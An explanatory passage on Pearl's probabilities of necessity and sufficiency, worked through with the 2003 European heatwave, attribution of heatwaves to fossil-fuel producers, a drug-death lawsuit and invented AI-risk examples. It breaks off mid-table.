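# Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency as measures of what causes AI risk

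## What the measures are and what they assume

The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency measure how far one event caused another. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an event which happened would not have happened without a given factor. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that introducing the factor would have produced the event in a case where both were absent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave both measures their present form in *Probabilities of causation* (1999). Epidemiologists, lawyers and climate scientists use them. They can also be applied to a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI), because the definitions require only an event that either happens or does not and a factor that is either present or absent. For example, a company might release a model with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run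 and modify the model's parameters, and somebody might then use the model in an attack. The release is the factor and the attack is the event.

People confuse how much the release raised the chance of this kind of attack with whether it caused the attack that happened. Showing that open weights make a certain kind of attack five times as likely doesn't show that they caused a particular attack, which might have happened anyway. Climate scientists sometimes make the opposite mistake by saying that emissions did not cause a particular event and only made events like it more probable. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* that this statement is often too conservative and can be wrong, since it may well be true that the event would not have occurred without the emissions.

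### Counterfactuals and structural models

PN and PS both rest on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had the factor been different. David Hume wrote in 1748 that without the cause the effect would never have existed, but this idea is awkward to calculate with because nobody can observe the same moment both with and without the factor. Pearl addresses this with a structural causal model, a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how other variables determine it. Whatever the model leaves out enters as background conditions, and a probability distribution over those conditions represents the modeller's uncertainty about them. To represent "had the factor been absent", the modeller replaces the factor's equation with the value "absent" and leaves every other equation unchanged.

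A calculation then has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and deduction. One of his examples is a firing squad. A court orders an execution with probability one half. If it does, a captain signals two riflemen, A and B, who always obey and never miss. Suppose A fired and the prisoner is dead, and we want to know whether the prisoner would have lived if A had not fired. Abduction means inferring the background from the known facts. Since A fired, the court must have ordered the execution. Action means removing the equation that makes A follow the captain and setting A to "does not fire". Deduction means working out what happens in the altered model. B still gets the signal and fires, and the prisoner dies, so the PN of A's shot is 0.

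PS starts from a world in which the prisoner is alive and A did not fire, which implies that the court gave no order. If A had fired in that world, the prisoner would have died, so PS is 1. The abduction step distinguishes these calculations from ordinary forecasting. A forecaster would have to average over what the court might decide, while someone looking back can use the prisoner's death as evidence of what it did decide.

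### The definitions, and where they come from

Write X = 1 when the factor is present and X = 0 when it is absent, and likewise Y = 1 or Y = 0 for the event. Let Y1 be what would happen with the factor and Y0 what would happen without it. With the vertical bar read as "given that", the measures are:

PN = P(Y0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0)

PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the chance that the event would occur with the factor but not without it. It is not conditioned on what actually happened. Without any special assumptions, PNS equals PN times the probability that the factor and event both occur, plus PS times the probability that neither does.

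Two simpler quantities use only frequencies. Let p1 be the probability of the event with the factor present and p0 its probability with the factor absent. The risk ratio is p1/p0. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR), a standard figure in climate science, is

FAR = 1 − p0/p1

or one minus the reciprocal of the risk ratio. It is the share of the event's probability that disappears along with the factor. Despite the word "attributable", there is no counterfactual anywhere in the formula, and Pearl regards most of its many names as misnomers for that reason. It takes extra assumptions to turn FAR into a statement about causes.

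Epidemiologists reached PN first. Their textbooks printed the FAR formula under names such as "attributable fraction", and by the late 1980s the fraction was being used in lawsuits and legislation about hazardous exposures. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, pointed out that the name covered at least three different quantities. Timing was part of the problem, because an exposure can bring forward a disease that the patient would have had later anyway. Whether such a case counts as excess depends on the deadline in the definition of the event. PN also depends on this deadline, so "an attack" must always mean an attack by a specified date.

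In 1989 the same two epidemiologists gave a counterfactual definition of the "probability of causation", from which PN developed. They took counterfactuals as given, while Pearl's paper ten years later derived them from structural models and added PS and PNS to PN. In a sequel with the same main title, *Probabilities of causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) worked out the tightest limits that data can place on all three measures, under weaker assumptions than Pearl had used.

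PS also has an origin in psychology. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposed that people explain the patterns they observe in terms of an unobservable "causal power". Cheng, Novick and colleagues (2021), in *Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning*, describe this power as the probability that a cause, when present, influences the effect. Tian and Pearl note that, for a cause that produces its effect, the formula for causal power is the same as the one for PS derived below.

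### Four types of situation

Once the background conditions are fixed, a structural model gives one definite outcome with the factor and one without it, so only four types of situation are possible. Epidemiologists have blunt names for these types, listed in *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching the subject. According to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Greenland and Robins described the scheme in 1986.

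| Type | Event with the factor? | Event without the factor? | Share of situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | yes | yes | a |
| Causal | yes | no | b |
| Preventive | no | yes | c |
| Immune | no | no | d |

Connecting these shares with observed frequencies requires exogeneity, the assumption that nothing influences both the presence of the factor and the event. If it holds, the mixture of types is the same whether the factor is present or absent, as if someone had assigned the factor by lottery, and the observed risks equal the risks under intervention. The firing squad example violates exogeneity because the captain's signal determines both whether A fires and whether the prisoner dies. Prisoners always die when A fires and always live when he does not, so the observed p1 is 1, the observed p0 is 0, and FAR is 1, even though PN is 0. If someone had forced A to hold his fire regardless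 of the order, prisoners would still have died half of the time.

Under exogeneity the bookkeeping is easy. With the factor present, the event happens in doomed and causal situations, so p1 = a + b. With it absent, the event happens in doomed and preventive situations, so p0 = a + c. The measures become

PN = b/(a + b), PS = b/(b + d), PNS = b.

Knowing p1, p0 and that the shares add up to 1 gives three equations for four unknown shares, so one share stays free. Subtracting p0 from p1 gives b − c, so b = p1 − p0 + c. PN depends on b, which can't be worked out without some knowledge of c, the preventive share.

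Pearl makes the point with a bet on a fair coin. A gambler bets on heads and wins a dollar without seeing the coin. Gamblers win half of the time whether they bet on heads or tails, so p1 and p0 are both one half and FAR is 0. But a win on heads means that the coin showed heads, so a bet on tails would have lost, and PN is 1. Now suppose that the bookmaker ignores the bets and pays out whenever the coin shows heads. The frequencies are the same, but the bet makes no difference and PN is 0. In the first game, half of the situations are causal and half preventive, while in the second, half are doomed and half immune. We can't tell the games apart from data on bets and winnings, even data from a randomised experiment, unless we also know how the payout works.

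Monotonicity is the assumption that removes the ambiguity. It states that the factor never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened, in other words that c = 0. Then b = p1 − p0, and the formulas follow at once:

PNS = p1 − p0

PN = (p1 − p0)/p1 = 1 − p0/p1

PS = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)

When both assumptions hold, PN equals FAR, and we can justifiably go from "the factor raised the chance" to "the factor probably caused this."

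In an invented example, the factor is a company's open-weights release of an AI model, and the event is a cyberattack that shuts down a country's payment system within five years. Suppose the risk is 1% with the release and 0.2% without it, a risk ratio of 5. Out of 1,000 equally likely sets of background conditions, the attack happens in 10 if the company releases the weights and in 2 if it does not. Under monotonicity, those 2 are doomed, 8 are causal and 990 are immune. PN is then 8/10, or 0.8. PS is 8/998, or about 0.008, because 998 of the sets contain no attack when there is no release. PNS is 8/1,000, or 0.008.

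The 0.8 means that if the release and the attack have both occurred, there is an 80% chance that the attack would not have occurred in those five years without the release. It is not the chance that a release ends in disaster, which is 1% here, and it does not mean that the release did 80% of the damage.

PN can also be much larger than PS in real data. Pearl uses the example of leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah who were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Leukaemia killed 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. Given both assumptions, PN is about 0.375 and PS about 0.00016. A child who died after high exposure would have had a somewhat better than one-in-three chance of surviving with low exposure, while a child who survived with low exposure would have had only a tiny chance of dying with high exposure.

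### When the factor can also prevent the event

Monotonicity is a strong assumption. Data alone cannot in general confirm it, so arguments for it usually have to come from knowledge of the mechanism. Pearl cites an argument by Robins and Greenland that even radiation exposure might conceivably benefit some people, since doctors use radiation to treat cancer. The assumption is open to similar doubt for open weights, because defenders can download them too.

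A milder assumption, that the factor raises every individual's risk but chance settles the rest, does not help. Pearl reports that Robins and Greenland tried this and could conclude no more than exogeneity alone allows. Even if the factor raises everyone's risk, some individuals may, by luck, escape an outcome they would have suffered without it.

Without monotonicity PN has a range instead of a value, and the four types give the range quickly. Keep exogeneity. The causal share b cannot be negative, and it cannot be less than p1 − p0, because b = p1 − p0 + c and c cannot be negative. From above, b cannot exceed p1, which is a + b, and it cannot exceed 1 − p0, which is b + d. Hence

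max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

and, since PN = PNS/p1,

max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)/p1.

Tian and Pearl credit the bounds on PN to Robins and Greenland. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same data could narrow them without a further assumption.

For a rare event, p1 is smaller than 1 − p0, so the upper bound is p1/p1, which is 1. In the payment-system case, PN is therefore between 0.8 and 1. It would be 1 if a release would have let defenders stop the attack in both of the 2 sets of conditions, out of 1,000, in which the attack happens without a release. Those 2 would then not be doomed, and all 10 attacks that follow a release would belong to the causal type. FAR is a lower bound on PN, and for the kind of AI disasters people worry about, the upper bound is 1.

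A floor is nearly useless unless it is high. If the risk were 1% with the release and 0.9% without it, FAR would be only 0.1, but without monotonicity PN could be anything from 0.1 to 1. A company that cited the low FAR in its defence would therefore have to defend monotonicity too. A factor can even lower the overall risk and still cause the one disaster that happens, just as a medicine that saves many patients may kill one. The Utah figure is also only a lower bound without monotonicity, so PN there is at least 0.375 and could be higher.

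The bounds tend to be narrower when the event is common. With p1 at 90% and p0 at 60%, PN lies between 0.33 and 0.44. But the bounds can be wide even for common events. In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl imagine a trial of a scarce vaccine in which older people survive 57% of the time with it and 37% without it. PNS, the proportion who would live with the vaccine and die without it, could be anywhere from 20% to 57%. For younger people, with survival rates of 55% and 45%, it could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. The average benefit is larger for the older group, but the trial doesn't establish which group has the higher PNS.

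Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, note that data do not generally fix the probabilities of causation at single values, and look for ways to narrow the ranges using incomplete knowledge of a causal structure. PS is much easier to bound closely for rare events. In the payment-system case, dividing the bounds on PNS by 1 − p0 gives a PS between 0.8% and 1.0%. Dropping the monotonicity assumption hardly changes this result.

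### Blame and planning

Hannart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with a man who fires a gun in what looks like an empty public place and hits someone a kilometre away. The victim would have been unharmed had the man not fired, so the probability of necessity (PN) is very close to 1. But a bullet fired over that distance almost never hits anybody, and a light gust would have diverted this one, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is close to 0. A court judging an injury that has already happened asks whether it would have happened without the shot, so it would still convict him even though the shot was unlikely to hit anyone.

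In the payment-system case too, PN is high (0.8 or more) and PS is low (below 1 in 100). Someone assigning blame after the attack would use PN. The usual standard in a civil suit is "more probable than not", which means a PN above one half. If exogeneity holds, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees that PN meets this standard, and courts have often used that ratio as a test. Tian and Pearl call the practice conservative, because FAR is a lower bound on PN, so PN may exceed one half even when the ratio is smaller.

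PN alone is a poor guide to what deserves the blame, though. Tian and Pearl compare a struck match with the oxygen in the room where a fire breaks out. The fire needed both, so each has a PN of 1, but the match has a much higher PS. Because oxygen is nearly always present, striking a match in a room with no fire will very likely start one, whereas adding oxygen to a room without it will start a fire only if somebody happens to be striking a match. Electricity would similarly have a PN of 1 for any cyberattack, though nobody would blame the attack on it.

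Someone planning ahead has to decide what to allow rather than explain a past attack. According to Hannart and colleagues, the planner needs PS to estimate the damage from leaving a factor in place and PN to estimate the benefit of removing it. For rare events, PS is practically the same as p1 − p0, the number of extra disasters per opportunity, which is the figure to multiply by the size of the harm. PN is 0.8 whether the risks with and without the factor are 1% and 0.2% or one in a million and one in five million, though hardly anyone would treat the two cases alike.

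Changes in the rest of the world also affect the measures differently, as Pearl proved in two short lemmas. Suppose that banks install a safeguard that stops half of all attacks on the payment system, whatever their source. The risk with the release falls to 0.5% and the risk without it to 0.1%. PN stays at 0.8, but PS halves to 0.004. Now suppose instead that a new, independent source of attacks appears, with a 1% chance of success. The risk with the release rises to about 2% and the risk without it to about 1.2%. PS stays at 0.008, but PN drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The release is no safer than before, and PN drops only because an attack that follows the release is now more likely to have happened anyway.

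Using PS to plan also assumes that background conditions stay the same between observation and decision. Tian and Pearl think this is reasonable for machines and for patients, whose constitutions change slowly, but less so for economies, where outside shocks keep arriving and people respond to one another. Attackers and defenders who watch each other's moves look much more like an economy than a patient, so a PS estimated from past releases may not hold for the next one.

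## The 2003 European heatwave

In the summer of 2003 a large part of continental Europe was hotter than in any other summer since records began in 1851. The heatwave is a good first case for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS) because climate scientists can simulate the world many times without the suspected cause, which isn't possible for most disasters.

Earlier that year, in *Liability for climate change* (2003), the physicist Myles Allen asked whether people could ever sue over damage to the climate. According to the New Statesman, he thought the problem of attribution was largely solved, and proposed a "mean likelihood-weighted liability", which averages over a range of possibilities. Hannart and colleagues credit Allen and his co-workers with the approach that became standard in climate science. It compares an event's probability in the world as it is (p1) with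 its probability without human influence (p0), and reports the fraction of attributable risk (FAR).

### Two simulated climates

Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, applied this approach to the heatwave. To define an event that either happens or does not, they set a threshold of 1.6°C above normal for the mean summer temperature over a large region of Europe. 2003 had passed this threshold, and no earlier year on record had. They then compared simulations of the twentieth-century climate that included human effects, such as greenhouse gases, with simulations without them. They concluded that human influence had very likely (with confidence above 90%) "at least doubled the risk of a heatwave exceeding this threshold magnitude".

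If the risk at least doubled, the FAR is at least one half. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the 2004 estimate as a risk ratio of 4 (range 2 to 10), which means a FAR of 75% (range 50% to 90%).

Researchers estimate p1 and p0 by fitting a statistical curve to the hottest simulated summers and reading the probability of passing the threshold off the curve. Counting how many runs of each kind contain a heatwave would be simpler but unreliable, because researchers can usually do only 10 to 100 runs, and events like this one occur less than once in a hundred simulated summers. If p1 is 0.008, for example, there is a 45% chance that 100 summers simulated with human influence will contain no heatwave. Because heatwaves are so rare in the simulations, the estimates depend on the shape of the curve in a region with few or no data points.

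For years climate scientists made claims only about the change in risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) cited the heatwave study in its Fourth Assessment Report but maintained that scientists could attribute only a change in the probability of extreme events to outside influences, not an individual event.

### From a risk ratio to necessity and sufficiency

Hannart and colleagues took the analysis of the heatwave a step further. Curves fitted to the simulations imply that a summer like 2003 would come once in 350 to 2,500 years without human influence and once in 100 to 1,000 years with it. For clarity, they picked 1,250 years from the first range and 125 years from the second. A return period of 125 years means a 1/125 chance in any one summer, so the probability is 0.008 with human influence (p1) and 0.0008 without it (p0).

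Of 10,000 equally likely versions of the summer of 2003, 80 contain the heatwave with emissions and 8 contain it without them. If emissions never prevent a heatwave, those 8 have one either way, another 72 have one only because of emissions, and 9,920 have none in either case. PN is therefore 72/80, or 0.9, and PS is 72/9,992, or 0.0072. In the IPCC's vocabulary, where "very likely" means at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heatwave and virtually certain not to have been a sufficient one.

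This 0.9 is the probability that the heatwave would not have happened without the emissions. It matches the 90% in the 2004 finding only by coincidence. In that finding, Stott and his co-authors were more than 90% confident that the risk had at least doubled.

The PN of 0.9 is also uncertain. It assumes return periods of 1,250 years without emissions and 125 years with them, which imply a risk ratio of 10, the top of the range that the Encyclopédie de l'environnement reports. With the central ratio of 4, PN would be 0.75, and with a ratio of 2 it would be 0.5. PS is below 1% in every case, because a summer like 2003 comes at most once a century even with emissions.

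A cause of a rare event typically has a high PN and a low PS. Greenhouse gases alone do not produce a record-hot summer, which also requires particular weather conditions. Hannart and colleagues note that the data for a rare event may support several necessary causes but seldom a sufficient one.

### Changing the definition of the event

So far the event has been a heatwave in one particular year. Somebody planning Europe's hospitals or power grid has no special interest in 2003 and may care more about whether such a heatwave happens at all over a long period. If every year has the same chance p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one heatwave in n years is

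1 − (1 − p)^n

With n set to 200, roughly the length of the industrial period, the chance is 0.80 with emissions and 0.15 without. PN is then 0.81 and PS is 0.76, and Hannart and colleagues round both to 0.8. PS has risen a hundredfold with no change in the climate.

| Event | p1 | p0 | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heatwave in one given summer | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| At least one heatwave in 200 years | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
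| At least one heatwave in 1,000 years | 0.9997 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.999 |

The last row applies the same formula to a longer period. Given enough time, a heatwave is practically certain with or without emissions, so emissions become sufficient for it but are no longer necessary.

The 200-year figures assume that the yearly chance of a heatwave with emissions was as high in 1803 as in 2003, which Hannart and colleagues call unrealistic. Warming built up gradually, so the chance was lower in earlier years. They expect a more realistic treatment to lower PN slightly and PS perhaps a good deal. For example, if the yearly chance rose linearly from 0.0008 to 0.008 over the two centuries, the chance of at least one heatwave would be 0.59 instead of 0.80, which gives a PN of 0.75 and a PS of 0.51.

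Lowering the temperature threshold has much the same effect as lengthening the period. Suppose the probability that the summer was not unusually cold is 0.95 without emissions and 0.999 with them. PN is then about 0.05 and PS is 0.98. Emissions were rarely needed to avoid an unusually cold summer, since most summers would not have been unusually cold anyway. But in the few summers that would have been, emissions would nearly always have prevented the cold.

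The right definition depends on its use. An insurance contract that covers a single named year calls for the one-year event, while a policy on adapting to climate change calls for a longer period. The choice is risky because researchers usually define the event after it has happened, and both the temperature measure and the threshold are, as Hannart and colleagues admit, largely arbitrary. The question "Did emissions cause the heatwave?" has no single answer until somebody specifies what counts as the heatwave and whether "cause" means a necessary or a sufficient one. Parties to a dispute would do well to agree on both before anybody calculates the probabilities.

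### The two assumptions

PN equals FAR only under exogeneity and monotonicity. Exogeneity, the assumption that nothing influences both the factor and the event, is easy to defend here because the modeller sets the greenhouse gas levels and the simulated weather cannot change them. It is also a reasonable assumption about the real world, since a hot summer cannot have caused the two centuries of emissions that came before it.

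Monotonicity fails if, under some background conditions, Europe passes the threshold without the extra greenhouse gases and stays below it with them. Hannart and colleagues consider this physically unrealistic for a broad class of events. Extra greenhouse gases make a summer hotter if everything else, including the weather, stays the same, but one of the field's critics argues that the weather would not have stayed the same.

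### Chaos and the single event

In *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, Pielke argues that it is not. Forecasts that start from slightly different conditions diverge after about ten days, and the real atmosphere is just as sensitive. A world without emissions would therefore have had different weather on any given day. Pielke cites an estimate that finding two matching weather patterns over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take about 10^30 years of records. He accepts that scientists can attribute changes in the statistics of weather. But he considers climate change itself to be a change in those statistics, which no more causes an extreme event than a change in a player's batting average causes a home run.

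This is a good argument against the claim that the exact weather of August 2003 would have occurred in a slightly cooler form, but a weaker one against the calculation above. That calculation counts any summer above the threshold as the event, so p0 already allows for different weather. Its factor is emissions, which are a physical input and not an average over past events.

Pielke's point matters for monotonicity, but chaos would raise PN rather than lower it. Suppose chaos made the weather in the two worlds completely unrelated. The heat of 2003 in our world would then carry no information about 2003 in the world without emissions. The chance of a heatwave there would be p0, or 0.0008, and PN would be 0.9992, which is within the range of 0.9 to 1 that exogeneity alone allows.

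A PN of 0.9992 isn't very useful, though, because anything that disturbed the atmosphere enough to reshuffle the weather would have the same PN, even if it caused no warming and left the risk of a heatwave unchanged. Pielke makes a similar point when he grants that a wide range of human activities cause the weather events that occur, but not in any predictable sense. A court or a planner wants to distinguish emissions from such activities, and FAR does so because it is 0 for anything that leaves the risk unchanged. For the heatwave, the FAR of 0.9 is therefore more useful, even if it is strictly a lower bound on PN.

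*The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (US National Academies, 2026) is more favourable to the field than Pielke is, but not for every kind of weather. Confidence is highest for extreme heat and cold, and for other events that a warmer atmosphere strongly affects, such as heavy rain over large areas. It is lowest for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which depend on processes too small for most global climate models to simulate. A heatwave is therefore close to the best case for these methods.

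### Many causes and imperfect models

The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth objected in 2012 that every weather event has many causes, so nobody can assert that carbon dioxide caused a particular one. Hannart and colleagues reply that this standard is far too strict, because it reserves the word "cause" for something both necessary and sufficient. A blocked weather system over Europe and a century of emissions may both have been necessary for the heatwave, and finding one does not rule out the other. Their reply seems right, but it does not explain how to divide responsibility among several necessary causes, and PN was never designed to do that.

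The simulations are a bigger worry, because climate models simplify the real climate and their p1 and p0 may differ from the true ones. Hannart and colleagues suggest treating model error as one more source of randomness, but do not go into the details. They also argue that PN, being a probability, already expresses how uncertain a causal claim is, but a PN of 0.9 expresses only uncertainty about the weather given a particular p1 and p0, not uncertainty about p1 and p0 themselves. One can include that uncertainty by averaging PN over the plausible values, in the spirit of Allen's proposal. For example, giving equal weight to risk ratios of 2, 4 and 10 means averaging PNs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which gives about 0.72. That is still above the one-half that civil courts require, but no longer "very likely".

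### Taking the weather as given

Researchers using a rival method, the "storyline" approach, take the weather pattern as given and estimate how much worse warming made the result, rather than how probable the event was. One study applied this approach to Hurricane Dorian, which struck North Carolina in 2019. According to Pielke, the researchers simulated the storm as it came ashore, then again over a sea as cool as before industrialisation. They estimated that warming increased the storm's extreme three-hourly rainfall by 8–18% and its total rainfall by 5–10%.

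Pielke calls this scientifically incorrect, because Dorian would not have existed in a world without human influence. He compares it to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married somebody else. He is right that the method can't explain why Dorian formed. But it can estimate how much extra rain a storm like Dorian drops over a warmer sea, which may be what matters to somebody designing drains.

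The storyline approach fits poorly with PN. Suppose a summer ends up 2.3°C above normal, and the same weather without warming would have been 0.9°C cooler. The summer would then have reached only 1.4°C, below the 1.6°C threshold, so warming was necessary for the heatwave. If the difference had been 0.5°C, the summer would have reached 1.8°C and counted as a heatwave anyway. With the weather fixed, a change of a few tenths of a degree in warming's contribution can move PN from 1 to 0, which is a good reason to report the degrees instead. But a storyline leaves out any effect of warming on how often the weather pattern occurs, which a comparison of p1 with p0 can include.

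### From all emissions to a single producer

In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace heatwaves to 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers, from ExxonMobil to the former Soviet Union, rather than to human influence as a whole, which cannot be sued. They began with 226 heatwaves from 2000–2023 in an international disaster database, including the French heatwave of August 2003, and dropped 13 that failed their statistical checks. For each of the remaining 213, they took the dates and region from the database and fitted a curve that shifts as the planet warms. They then compared the heatwave's probability at the global temperature of its own year with its probability at the 1850–1900 average.

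Climate change made all 213 heatwaves more likely. It made the typical heatwave of 2000–2009 about 20 times as likely, and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times. Given exogeneity and monotonicity, those ratios give PNs of 0.95 and 0.995. At the low end, it made a heatwave in India in May 2006 only 22% more likely, which gives a PN of 0.18. It made 55 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely, and the paper describes these as virtually impossible without climate change.

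Such very large ratios are very uncertain, but the uncertainty affects PN less. For the 2021 heatwave in the US Pacific Northwest, the central estimate of the ratio is above 10,000 and the lower bound is 7, which still gives a PN of 0.86. An earlier analysis found a ratio of at least 150 for the same heatwave, and Quilcaille and colleagues attribute the difference to how each team defined the event and to how rare it was.

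To estimate each producer's contribution, the researchers next counted the carbon dioxide and methane from its whole supply chain, including what its customers burned. They then ran a simplified climate model with and without those emissions. Of about 1.30°C of warming by 2023, the 180 producers together account for 0.67°C, and the 14 largest for 0.33°C.

Turning degrees into probabilities is harder, because the same fraction of a degree changes the probability of a heatwave much more in a climate that is already warm. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore calculated each producer's effect on a heatwave in two ways. They removed the producer's emissions from a world with everybody's emissions, and added them to a world without the other producers' emissions. They averaged the two results, divided the average by the preindustrial probability of the heatwave and added 1 to get a multiplier. By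 this measure, the former Soviet Union made 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely, and Elgaugol, the smallest producer by emissions, did the same for 16.

These multipliers differ from the risk ratios that give PN. In an invented example, a heatwave had a yearly chance of one in ten million before industrialisation and has a chance of 5% now. Without one company's emissions, today's chance would be 4.8%. In a world without the other producers, the company's emissions would add almost nothing to the chance. The average of the two effects is 0.1 percentage points, which is 10,000 times the preindustrial chance, so the company gets a multiplier of about 10,000. Its PN is 1 − 4.8/5, or 0.04, because the heatwave would very probably have happened without the company.

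Quilcaille and colleagues infer from the multipliers that these producers' emissions alone would have made possible heatwaves that were otherwise virtually impossible. The example shows that this inference is unreliable, because a huge multiplier can come entirely from what a producer adds on top of everybody else's warming. To find PN, one would need to calculate how much removing the producer from today's world would lower the heatwave's probability, then divide that by today's probability.

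The choice of measure can make a producer look decisive or trivial. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely, and made the 213 heatwaves 0.04°C hotter on average. The ranges can also be wide. Scientific American's *Big Oil's Emissions Caused about 25 Percent of Heat Waves since 2000* gives a central estimate that ExxonMobil's emissions made the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely, with a lower bound of a 19% increase in likelihood.

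Using the subtraction in court raises a further problem. It removes a producer's emissions and leaves everyone else's unchanged, which assumes that no competitor would have sold the missing fuel. If competitors would have replaced half of it, the producer's effect on the climate would be roughly half as large. The database also has gaps. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, and Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2026) called for more complete records when they presented the results again.

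### What a court would still need

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, extend the causal chain to economic losses. They estimate that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. Returning to the question Allen asked in 2003, they declare the scientific case for climate liability closed.

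In *Heatwaves linked to emissions of individual fossil-fuel and cement producers* (2025), a commentary on the work of Quilcaille's team, the legal scholars Michael Gerrard and Jessica Wentz noted that no court had yet held emitters financially liable for climate change. They blamed unresolved legal questions rather than weak science. One such question is whether a producer should be liable for fuel that its customers burned, when governments allowed and even subsidised the production. Yoder (2026), in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*, describes scores of cases moving slowly towards trial, including one for wrongful death. Resilience's *Juliana Leon died in a climate-linked heat wave* (2026) covers a daughter's suit against oil companies over her mother's death, reportedly the first over an individual death in a climate-related disaster.

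A suit of that kind changes the event again, from a heatwave to one person's death. A high PN for the heatwave does not guarantee a high PN for the death, because some people who die in a heatwave would have died without it. Quilcaille and colleagues warn that applying FAR directly to the harm ignores how exposed and how vulnerable people were. Defining a heatwave as a yes-or-no event is also a problem here. Without one company's emissions, the heatwave might still have come, a few hundredths of a degree cooler, and no one can determine from a climate model whether that would have saved a particular person.

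## A lawsuit over a drug death

Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit to show how much we can learn from statistics about one person's death. Mr A died after taking a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease. The plaintiff argues that the drug killed him. The manufacturer cites a randomised trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 2/16, or 0.125, so the drug looks like a minor factor.

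The plaintiff replies that Mr A chose to take the drug, whereas researchers assigned it to people in the trial. Among patients who decided for themselves, 2 in 1,000 of those who took the drug died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who did not. The manufacturer wants the court to ignore these records as biased, since dying patients might be especially keen to take a drug that eases their symptoms.

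Together, the two sets of figures imply that the probability of necessity (PN) is 1, which means that Mr A would have lived without the drug. This is so even though the patients in the records who took the drug died much less often, which at first sight helps the manufacturer.

### Combining a trial with records of what people chose

Equal numbers of patients in the records took and avoided the drug, say 1,000 of each. Of these 2,000 patients, 2 who took the drug and 28 who avoided it died. According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 patients die if nobody takes the drug, or 28 of these 2,000. The 28 who died without the drug account for all of those deaths, so none of the 1,000 who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug must therefore have killed both of the users who died.

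The same reasoning gives a general bound. Deaths in a world without the drug fall into two groups: those among people who avoided it anyway, which the records show, and those among people who took it, which nobody can observe. The trial gives the total, so subtraction gives the second group. No more than that number of the users who died can have been doomed in any case. Hence

PN ≥ [P(Y = 1) − P(Y0 = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

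Here P(Y = 1) is the overall death rate in the records (0.015), P(Y0 = 1) is the trial's death rate without the drug (0.014), and P(X = 1, Y = 1) is the share of all patients who took the drug and died (0.001). The bound is 0.001/0.001, or 1. There is also an upper bound,

PN ≤ [P(Y0 = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

which allows for the possibility that the drug saved some of its users. In this case it is far above 1 and adds nothing. Neither bound requires exogeneity or monotonicity, and if monotonicity does hold, PN equals the lower bound (or 0.42 in the AI example below).

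The trial misleads the court because its patients, unlike Mr A, did not choose whether to take the drug. The manufacturer guessed that dying patients would seek the drug out, but the figures imply that they avoided it. By choosing it, Mr A therefore showed that he was not one of those patients. The trial assigned them to both groups at random, and their deaths make it hard to detect the few that the drug caused.

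The records alone would mislead the court even more, because they give a FAR of 1 − 28/2, or −13, as if the drug prevented deaths. Tian and Pearl derive a correction for self-selection that applies under monotonicity. The correction is the death rate among people who avoid the drug minus the trial's death rate without it, divided by the share of all patients who both took the drug and died. Here it is (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001, or 14. Adding it to the FAR gives a probability of necessity of −13 + 14 = 1.

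Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and small changes to them would change the result. If 26 of the patients who avoided the drug had died instead of 28, the lower bound would be 0 and PN could be anything from 0 to 1. If 29 had died, the trial and the records would contradict each other. Rarer harms make the denominator smaller, so a small error in the death rates matters more. To estimate the lower bound here to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, researchers would need about five million patients in the no-drug half of the trial, even if the records were perfect. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, note that most work on such bounds assumes large enough samples, and offer a method for calculating the size required.

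Combining the data also provides a check on monotonicity, the assumption that the drug never saves anyone. If it holds, the overall death rate in the records (15 per 1,000) must lie between the trial's rates without the drug (14) and with it (16). A rate outside that range would mean that the drug saves some patients or that the two studies sampled different populations.

### People who choose an unmonitored model

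Self-selection probably works the other way round for AI, because someone planning a crime has a reason to prefer a model that no company monitors. In an invented example, half of the population chooses an unmonitored model. The factor is access to such a model, and the event is a person committing online fraud within a year. The table compares this example with the drug case.

| | Drug | Unmonitored model |
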